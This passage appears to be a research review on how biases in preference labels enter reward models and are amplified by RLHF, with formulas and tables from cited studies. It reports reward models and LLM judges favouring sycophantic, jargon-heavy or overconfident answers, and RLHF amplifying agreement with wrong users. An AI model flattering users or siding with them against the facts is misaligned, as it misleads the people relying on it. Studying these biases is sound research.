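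Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Across the five features, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. People mildly disliked the padded, vague or jargon-heavy versions that the reward models favoured, but they favoured list formatting about as much as the models did. The reward models also chose answers that agreed with the user about as often as people did, though often on different pairs.

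All four reward models learned from the same collection of preference data, called Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 2,500 of its pairs and counted the winners when only one answer had a given feature. It is possible to put their counts next to those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues by setting aside the pairs in which both replies agreed equally with the user:

| Feature | Dataset | Share of pairs won by the answer with more of it |
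|---|---|---|
| List formatting | Skywork | 65.5% |
| Agreement with the user | HH-RLHF | 59% |
| Agreement with the user | Chatbot Arena | 59% |
| Jargon | Skywork | 54.4% |
| Agreement with the user | Community Alignment | 52% |

These counts don't control for quality, so some of the advantage may be deserved. Apart from lists, the numbers are also rather small. Jargon is the feature most relevant to authority, because it makes a text sound expert. The labels favour it by only a few points over an even split, yet the trained reward models overrate it so much that they disagree with people on most pairs. The labels alone can't fully explain that. Training may have enlarged a slight tilt, or the reward models may have inherited a bias towards jargon from the language models they were built from. Bharadwaj and colleagues add that the people in their experiment saw the jargon in isolation,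 which probably made it more noticeable than it had been to the original labellers.

To correct the bias, they found training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept that answer as the loser. With enough of these examples in the data, jargon no longer predicts which answer wins. Further training on the new pairs cut the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the biggest improvements for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1). The reward models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of general quality, hardly changed.

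The repair backfired slightly for agreement with the user, raising the reward models' disagreement with people from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already been choosing sycophantic answers a little less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap. Disagreement over lists also rose. These failures show that the pairs control the preference, for better or worse. The network's architecture and pretraining stayed the same throughout, so the labels are a cause that developers can act on, although this doesn't prove that the labels created the bias.

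### Authority itself and its outward signs

None of these experiments showed people the same answer with and without attribution to a named expert. Hosking and colleagues varied tone, and Bharadwaj and colleagues varied vocabulary. Two of the features that Sharma and colleagues used come closer to this comparison. The "authoritative" feature describes confident, forceful writing that may lack nuance, and the "better supported" feature describes a reply's use of references and citations. Only the second involves an outside source, and it doesn't distinguish a famous source from an obscure one.

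The evidence on human labels is almost entirely about the outward signs of authority. A rater who trusts a confident tone might plausibly also trust a professor's name, but this is a guess. A title is more noticeable than a tone, so it might instead make a careful rater suspicious. The newer LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested do mark answers down for invented citations.

Replies with sources are easier to check and may well be better on average, so preferring them would not necessarily be a bias either.

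### Familiar text

Raters also seem to prefer text of the kind a language model expects. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), which gave typicality bias its name in this field, models the reward behind people's choices as true quality plus a multiple of the base model's log-probability:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the base model gives to that answer, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Raters care only about quality when $\alpha$ is zero and give extra credit to predictable text when it is positive.

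Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ are the difference between their rewards:

$$r_{\text{true}}(x,y_1) - r_{\text{true}}(x,y_2) + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

This also suggests how to estimate $\alpha$. In pairs of equal quality the first two terms cancel, so the remaining influence of the base model's probabilities on people's choices gives $\alpha$. Equal quality is hard to establish, so researchers use correctness as a proxy. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarise the finding that even among answers matched on correctness, annotators tend to favour those to which base models assign higher probability.

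Suppose, purely for illustration, that $\alpha = 0.5$ and the base model assigns one of two equally good answers ten times the probability of the other. The odds that a rater prefers the more likely answer are $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2 to 1, so raters choose it 76% of the time. The unconventional answer needs an advantage of $0.5 \times \ln 10 \approx 1.15$ in true quality to be chosen half the time. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove this bias. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it, because it is part of what people prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise attributes the sameness of trained models' output to the data as well as the training algorithm.

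The estimate may partly reflect a preference for clarity rather than familiarity. Two answers can both be correct while one is clearer, and clear writing is probably easier to predict. Typicality bias is also weak evidence of whether raters side with the majority on a disputed question, because the correction of a well-known myth can be as much a stock phrase as the myth itself.

### What happens to the raters who disagree

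Developers often collect several labels for a pair and then reduce them to one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual labels behind two datasets previously published only in combined form. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair, and they disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs, leaving aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each pair, the figure was 24%.

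In most of these disagreements, the people who were outvoted had a different taste or had read the prompt in another sensible way, rather than making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues read samples of divided pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The length of the answers played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts played a part in about a fifth, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24% respectively.

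Reward model training commonly uses the majority's choice as the label, which makes a vote of three to one look the same as a vote of four to none. The original release of HelpSteer2 went further and left out the pairs with high disagreement. Both steps can strengthen a leaning that the raters share. Suppose each rater independently has a 70% chance of preferring the more authoritative-sounding of two equally good answers. If three raters vote, the majority prefers that answer 78% of the time. If the developers keep only the unanimous pairs, the odds are

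$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7$$

and the authoritative-sounding answer wins 93% of the pairs that remain. In general, keeping only pairs on which $n$ independent raters agree multiplies the log-odds of the shared leaning by $n$. HelpSteer2's filter is milder than a demand for unanimity, so its effect would be smaller. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's argument about juries. Voting brings out whatever most voters have in common, and that can be good judgement or a common weakness.

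The argument for filtering preference labels is that some are worthless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no real preference to report. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. A rater with no opinion still has to choose an answer. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters whose own answers were most inconsistent, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had been answering purely at random, removing them should not have pushed the averages so far in one direction.

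Removing raters who contradict themselves gets rid of people without stable views, but removing pairs on which raters contradict each other also discards the considered judgements of a minority. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of harm, so their results don't show whether raters without an opinion lean towards authority or familiar claims. A confident tone could plausibly sway such raters, but none of these studies tested that.

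Raters can also share a bias because they share working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) model the probability of a choice as depending on the rater's state, such as stress, so the data reflect an average over raters' states. A large dataset averages out the effects of those states if they scatter around zero, but if working conditions push most raters in the same direction, more labels only measure the shifted average more precisely. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have no measurements yet. They focus on distressing work, but the same reasoning applies to a tight time limit or a ban on looking things up, which affects everyone on a project.

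### Labels written by language models

Language models now produce many preference labels in place of people. They don't get tired, and developers can give them written principles to follow, but they have their own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their response pairs to three LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) as well as to the reward models. The judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Training on the judges' labels would therefore have rewarded sycophancy more than training on the human labels.

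One might expect written principles to prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026) tested labels guided by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a document that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers turned the constitution into 329 criteria that a language model can score separately, and used 89 of them. Three open models each scored a set of answers on these criteria and ranked the answers according to the constitution. The researchers then used a linear model to estimate how much weight each criterion had in the rankings.

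The weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS 20B, but close to zero for Qwen3 14B and positive for Gemma 3 12B. With other scores held equal, Gemma ranked more sycophantic answers higher, despite the instructions. The grader scored sycophancy by comparing each answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, so Gemma was not simply rewarding answers that happened to agree with the user. However, the weight depends on the 88 other criteria, some of which may overlap with sycophancy, and the same model produced both the scores and the rankings. Gaebler and colleagues could see the problem because sycophancy had its own weight, and they corrected it by adding a penalty.

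Vaguer instructions may make these biases worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an LLM judge turn general values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well on them. After 1,000 steps, the model inappropriately agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria stressed a value than when they suppressed it. That is a small effect, especially since the researchers had picked 20 values out of 3,602 for being likely to cause trouble. Values picked at random shifted the model in both directions.

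All three results concern agreement with the user. The evidence on authority in AI labels comes from tests of LLM judges. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, for example, found that GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's. If a developer used such a judge to label pairs of answers whose sources were visible, its preference would enter the training data directly. A dataset labelled by one model also lacks the differences between people that might have weakened this bias or at least revealed it.

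## How a reward model turns preferences into a score

A reward model is usually a language model with its last step replaced. The new step combines the network's internal activity at the end of a text into a single number, instead of using it to predict what comes next. The model's input is a prompt and one answer, with no information about who labelled the training pairs or why they chose as they did.

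### Fitting scores to choices

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, usually the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_A$ to answer $y_B$ is

$$P(y_A \succ y_B) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B))}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$, this means minimising the loss

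$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser, and it grows as the loser's score rises relative to the winner's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

Suppose many raters compare answers A and B, and 60% of the choices go to A. If A scores $d$ points more than B, the average loss is

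$$-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$.

The same score gap can come from very different groups of raters. Every rater might lean slightly towards A and choose it six times out of ten, or 60% of raters might always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. Both groups produce the same split of labels, so the reward model gives A the same small lead, though optimisation can later turn that lead into a near-certain choice of A.

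### How one score combines different raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that Bradley-Terry training combines raters' preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, so the reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count is the probability that it beats another answer, averaged over the alternatives.

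This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility, which is how much the raters value each answer on average. In the invented example below, most raters are new to the subject and the rest are specialists. The first two rows show how much each group values three answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | A: quotes a famous professor | B: explains the reasoning | C: gives only the conclusion |
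|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (60%) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Specialists (40%) | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Borda count, A and B only | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Borda count, all three | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

If raters compare only A and B, A gets the higher score, although B is much better on average. A label doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, so each newcomer's mild preference for A counts as much as each specialist's strong preference for B. With two answers, the Borda count always gives the majority's choice the higher score.

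Adding C gives B the highest Borda count, even though 60% of the raters prefer A to B, because everyone prefers B to C while the specialists prefer C to A. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted score of B is about 0.31 above that of A. The reward model then predicts that A would beat B 42% of the time, but the actual rate is 60%.

The new ranking matches the average utilities here only by luck. If the newcomers valued A at 10 instead of 6, A would have the highest average, 6.4, and a majority of raters would prefer it to each of the other answers. But no rater's choices would change, so B would still come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone.

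The two rankings do agree if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Careless clicking might meet that condition, but a taste for credentials in one group of raters doesn't, because it affects only the answers that mention credentials. An advantage of ignoring strength of feeling is that it stops a few people with extreme views from dominating the result.

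The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs of answers and a network that can give each answer any score. Real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, so the network has to generalise from features that many answers share.

### Cues that stand in for truth

A reward model learns to score any feature of the text that helps predict which answer raters prefer. Suppose raters always choose the correct answer, whether or not it cites a source, and that when only one of two answers cites a source, that answer is correct 70% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones gets the lowest loss by scoring the one with the citation $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher. It therefore learns to reward citations even though the raters don't care about them.

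The reward model's bonus for citations is close to calibrated deference as long as new answers resemble the training data, because the bonus matches a citation's value as evidence. It becomes authority preference if people or models start adding citations to weak answers, or if the reward model gives the full bonus even when it can judge the content directly. Any liking raters have for citations themselves makes the bonus larger.

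Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, showed that a few examples can teach a reward model to favour bold text or lists. They started with UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed all the answers with either kind of formatting. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained reward models on this data and tested each on 200 pairs that differed only in this formatting.

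| Share of added pairs | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The added 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs, but they are the dataset's only evidence about the format, because the researchers had removed the rest. In ordinary data, other pairs with lists would dilute their effect. Citations may be closer to the experimental case, since they are probably rare in ordinary preference data. Only about 1 to 3% of answers contained a link in the four datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. A few hundred consistent labels might therefore be enough to determine how a reward model treats sources, though nobody has planted a bias towards authority in this way.

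The slight preference for bold text was present before any planting, so if it is more than chance, it must have another source. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points to the language model from which reward training starts.

Ordinary preference data can also teach a reward model to favor style over substance. The RM-Bench test includes easy pairs, in which the better answer is also more elaborately styled, and hard pairs, in which the worse answer is. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the original Skywork preference data, the collection behind the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. The reward model chose the better answer in 87.6% of easy pairs but only 42.4% of hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

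Better data can largely fix this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that an older Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B got 49.3% of hard pairs right, while its successor, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, got 86.5%. The weakness is therefore not an inevitable result of the starting network.

### Five biases in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from this newer Skywork series, one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one built on a network called DeBERTa. The three Skywork models share a training process but start from different language models. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, in subjects from school mathematics to general knowledge.

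| Reward model | Accuracy with a short correct answer | Accuracy with a long correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
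| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |

For the length test, each reward model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The correct solution was either short or padded to almost three times the length. DeBERTa showed the familiar preference for long answers. The other four were biased against them, apparently because their developers overcorrected when curating the training data to remove a preference for length.

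The hedging test measured overconfidence. All five models were less likely to score a correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Any small loss of usefulness from hedging hardly justifies choosing a wrong answer. When both versions were wrong, the models usually scored the confident one higher. On mathematics questions, the Skywork model based on Llama gave the hedged version the higher score less than 1% of the time. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed errors in assertive answers, so reward models' preference for confidence may come partly from the labels they are trained on.

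To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer. They counted only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion. The models then chose a wrong suggestion in 24 to 63% of cases. When the user suggested the correct answer, the models chose it 60 to almost 100% of the time. Some of the shift towards wrong suggestions may be reasonable, because a model can rank the correct answer first by a tiny margin, and a user's opinion is some evidence. The figures differ widely between the three Skywork models, so shared training alone does not determine how sycophantic a reward model is.

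Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also varied with the position of the correct option. The standard deviation across positions was 15 to 28 points for DeBERTa, depending on the dataset, and 1 to 17 points for the newer models.

In their last test, on writing style, Fein and colleagues had ten language models each estimate how predictable 4,800 answers were. They then checked whether reward rose with an answer's predictability to one model relative to the others. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute size, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Comparing each model with the others removes the predictability common to all ten, so this isn't a test of typicality bias.

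Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. For hedging, they averaged the reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and subtracted the average over plain ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that represents hedging. If $h$ is the activity for a new answer, they replace it with

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

and compute the score from $h'$. This removes everything the activity contains along that direction, so it works best when the bias lies there and useful information doesn't.

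The correction worked well for hedging, reducing the accuracy loss to less than 2 points in every model. It also helped with length, raising the AllenAI model's accuracy with long correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5%, close to its 81.9% with short ones. For answer order, it helped some models and hardly changed others. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell by less than 1 point.

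The correction worked poorly on sycophancy. On MMLU exam questions, it reduced how often the AllenAI model sided with a wrong user from 50% to 36%. But when the model had been wrong and the user was right, it also reduced how often the model accepted the user's answer, from 83% to 37%. On mathematics questions, the correction made the model side with wrong users more often. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user overlaps with useful signals inside the network. This would be expected if the model uses the user's suggestion partly as evidence, since ignoring all users also means ignoring those who are right. The researchers also judged writing style too complex for this kind of correction.

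### Tests with citations and expert style

The users in Fein and colleagues' study claim no expertise, so the results provide little evidence about authority. The most direct evidence comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, which tested seven reward models on 380 pairs of answers. A language model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer contained citations or authoritative references and the better one didn't. Each reward model then misjudged between 3.5% and 12.4% of the pairs it had judged correctly before the rewriting. Assertive wording had a larger effect (6.3% to 28.1%), and attractive formatting had the largest (20.4% to 50.2%).

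The lowest of these figures for citations may not reflect a preference, because rewriting an answer can change its score for other reasons. Across all the kinds of rewriting in the study, the Skywork model based on Llama went from right to wrong on 288 pairs and from wrong to right on 243, a difference that could be due to chance. With citations, it went from right to wrong on about 11 pairs. Zhang and colleagues' tests of web links also gave mixed results. One reward model preferred the version with a link in 64.5% of pairs, and another in only 27%.

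Some reward models seem to score expert-sounding answers higher even without a source. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. To test a proposed reason, they added the relevant feature to the lower-scoring answer, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and checked whether both scores moved as predicted. In 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspected biases, including assertive wording and a "polished prestige style", such as "you may anticipate" instead of "you can expect".

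Like Bharadwaj and colleagues, He and colleagues then added the suspicious features to losing answers and trained the reward model further on those pairs. This raised RM-Mistral's accuracy on a set of bias tests from 69.0% to 74.5%, while the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 70.1%. A second reward model also improved by more than the extra data could explain, but a newer Skywork model barely changed. The tests cover many biases, so the overall accuracy doesn't show how much the preference for prestige fell.

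The effect of stated majorities is harder to test in the usual form. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, the majority cue is a claim that most people prefer one answer to the other, which doesn't suit a reward model that reads one answer at a time. An experimenter could instead put "most doctors agree" inside an answer, or replace the user's opinion in the prompt with a majority's. No published study seems to have done either with reward models, or to have varied the rank of a named endorser as Mammen and colleagues did with language models. Reward models' response to stated majorities and professional rank therefore remains largely unmeasured, although their sensitivity to confidence and to users is well documented.

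### Whose opinions the scores match

Labellers' shared views may also show up in a reward model's scores. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven older reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The models scored every possible reply to each question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages:

$$P(\text{reply } c) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

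where $q$ is the question and the sum runs over all the replies to it. Elle then compared these percentages with the real answers of 60 demographic groups.

How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the order of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and almost uncorrelated for US citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

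This ranking is hard to interpret. A reward model that gave every reply a similar score would best match whichever group was most evenly divided. The shared ranking could therefore partly reflect small differences in score rather than agreement with Southern opinions. Elle also compared the models with survey respondents, not with the people who labelled their training data, so the results can't show that labellers passed on their own views.

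A reward model's general accuracy is a poor guide to biases of this kind. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that reward models could avoid some stereotypes while reinforcing others, and that their scores on standard tests were only inconsistently related to this behaviour.

### Keeping the disagreement

Several proposals try to keep the information about raters that a single score loses. If developers know which group or instruction produced each label, they can train a separate reward model for each group or instruction. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness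 model in 3.7%, and a model trained on both kinds of labels in 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful replies, so a developer would still have to decide how to combine the helpfulness and harmlessness models.

Often nobody has recorded the group. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore proposed a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores, for instance with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that A beats B becomes

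$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ marks an answer on which the labels conflict. On the separate helpfulness and harmlessness data, the text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. On the combined data it explained only 53%, so the model detected the conflict without knowing that the labels came from two sets of instructions.

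Using the average of each distribution didn't reduce the preference for harmful replies, but judging answers by the bottom 1% of their distribution reduced it to 20.3%, or to 13.4% in a version that divides scores into categories. Accuracy on helpfulness was about 2 points lower than with an ordinary reward model. However, the method can only detect a bias on which raters differ. If they all slightly favour a confident tone, their labels don't show the kind of conflict the method relies on.

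Elle tested naming a group in the prompt, which would take fewer resources than using several reward models, but found no evidence that prompting was enough to overcome the models' existing leanings.

A different approach replaces the overall judgement with written criteria. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average decided the winner. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback than in data from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave only an overall preference. In AlpacaEval, 42.8% of winning answers and 16.8% of losing ones contained bold text, compared with 3.2% and 2.6% in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the criteria directed GPT-4's attention to content, but the answers also came from different sets of models, and bold text was rare in UltraFeedback.

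Scoring qualities separately doesn't remove every bias either. ArmoRM, a reward model that does this, showed no preference for or against lists in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it still gave the higher score to the version with bold text in 98% of pairs.

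## How optimisation enlarges a bias in the reward

A reward model only scores answers, so developers change what a language model writes by training it to produce answers that score well. With no other constraint, the language model would end up producing only the highest-scoring answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model, usually one that has already gone through SFT. The size of the penalty determines how strongly training favours answer A from the earlier example, which 60% of raters preferred to answer B and which the reward model scored 0.405 higher.

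### How a small lead becomes a near-certain choice

Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability after training. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty, whose average is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The optimisation strength β is large when the penalty is weak. (Many papers use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse.) The best possible model is

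$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing two answers removes $Z(x)$:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\beta(A)}{\pi_\beta(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \beta\,\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

So training adds β times the score gap to the log-odds. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the new model gives A 60% of the time at β = 1, the same share as the raters. With the same labels and reward model, it gives A 88% of the time at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

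| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 54.4% | 54.4% | 71% | 85% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% | 99.98% |

The second row uses the share of Skywork pairs in which Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the preferred answer had more jargon. If a reward model learned exactly that preference and the answers did not otherwise differ, a language model trained with it at β = 10 would give the jargon-heavy answer 85% of the time.

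Filtering the labels also multiplies the log-odds of a shared leaning. Keeping only pairs on which three independent raters agree triples them, and training at β = 5 then multiplies the result by five. Together, the two steps raise a leaning of 55% to 95%.

The formula also shows what happens to typicality bias, the extra credit that raters give to predictable text. If the reward is true quality plus $\alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, then

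$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha\beta}\,e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 5, the exponent on the starting probability is 3.5. If the starting model writes a stock phrase twice as often as an equally good alternative, the trained model writes it about 11 times as often. Training can therefore strengthen the part of consensus preference that concerns familiar wording, even if no label refers to what most people think.

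These figures describe the endpoint of ideal training. Real training often stops earlier, and a network can't adjust the probability of each answer separately.

### Preference collapse

The penalty stops the model from always giving the majority's answer, but it introduces its own bias. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) first consider training without the penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, that answer gets a slightly higher reward, and a model that only maximises reward gives it every time.

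With the penalty, the result also depends on how often the starting model gives each answer. At β = 1, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose the starting model gives B four times as often as A. The final odds of A are then 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so the model gives A only 27% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer it. If the starting model gives A 1% of the time, training raises this to only 1.5%. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. It can suppress the answer preferred by a minority of raters or, as in this example, by a majority.

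More labels or a better reward model would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the labels are a fair sample and that the reward model fits them perfectly. A higher β reduces the influence of the starting model, but it also exaggerates the raters' majority.

The proposed correction replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Its average is the entropy of the model's answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. Training then maximises

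$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big)$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another does not increase the objective, so $r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$ must be the same for every answer. This gives $\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$, and the model gives A 60% of the time, whatever its initial probabilities. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only bonus with that property, apart from terms that don't affect the result.

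When Xiao and colleagues applied the bonus directly, it ruined one of their two models. The bonus rewards spreading probability over possible strings of words, nearly all of which are meaningless. Text from OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. Xiao and colleagues then limited the bonus to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. By their measure, this brought the models' preferences between pairs of answers 29 to 41% closer to the reward model's.

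The repaired method's answers were about twice as long in the best settings, and their entropy was lower than under the ordinary penalty in every setting, even though the method is supposed to encourage variety. The starting models' preferences between two sampled answers were usually close to 0 or 100%. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this is partly because a long answer has a lower probability than a short one. If so, much of the collapse they measured reflects length rather than opinion.

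*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis, and proves that both reward-model training and DPO can amplify a majority's preference by orders of magnitude. The ordinary penalty does two jobs, since it keeps the model close to its starting point and also keeps its answers varied. The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two jobs separate weights. If $a$ is the weight on variety and $b$ the weight on staying close, the best model is

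$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{b/a}\,e^{r(x,y)/a}$$

Setting $a = 1$ stops training from enlarging the raters' majority, and $b$ can be as small as fluent text allows.

Both corrections stop a bias from growing, but neither removes it. If 60% of raters prefer an answer because it quotes a professor, a model that perfectly matches the raters' preferences will give that answer 60% of the time. Matching suits questions of taste, and Xiao and colleagues recommend it only for prompts without a single correct answer. On a factual question, a judge shouldn't be wrong as often as its raters were.

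### When agreement earns more reward

Most prompts have a huge number of possible answers, so the useful question is how training changes the share of answers with some feature. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answer it for agreement with a user who is wrong. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\ e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

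If the starting model's answers with the feature have a higher $e^{\beta r}$ on average than its other answers, the covariance is positive and the feature becomes more common. The theorem is not specific to sycophancy, so $g$ could also mark answers that cite an authority or side with a majority.

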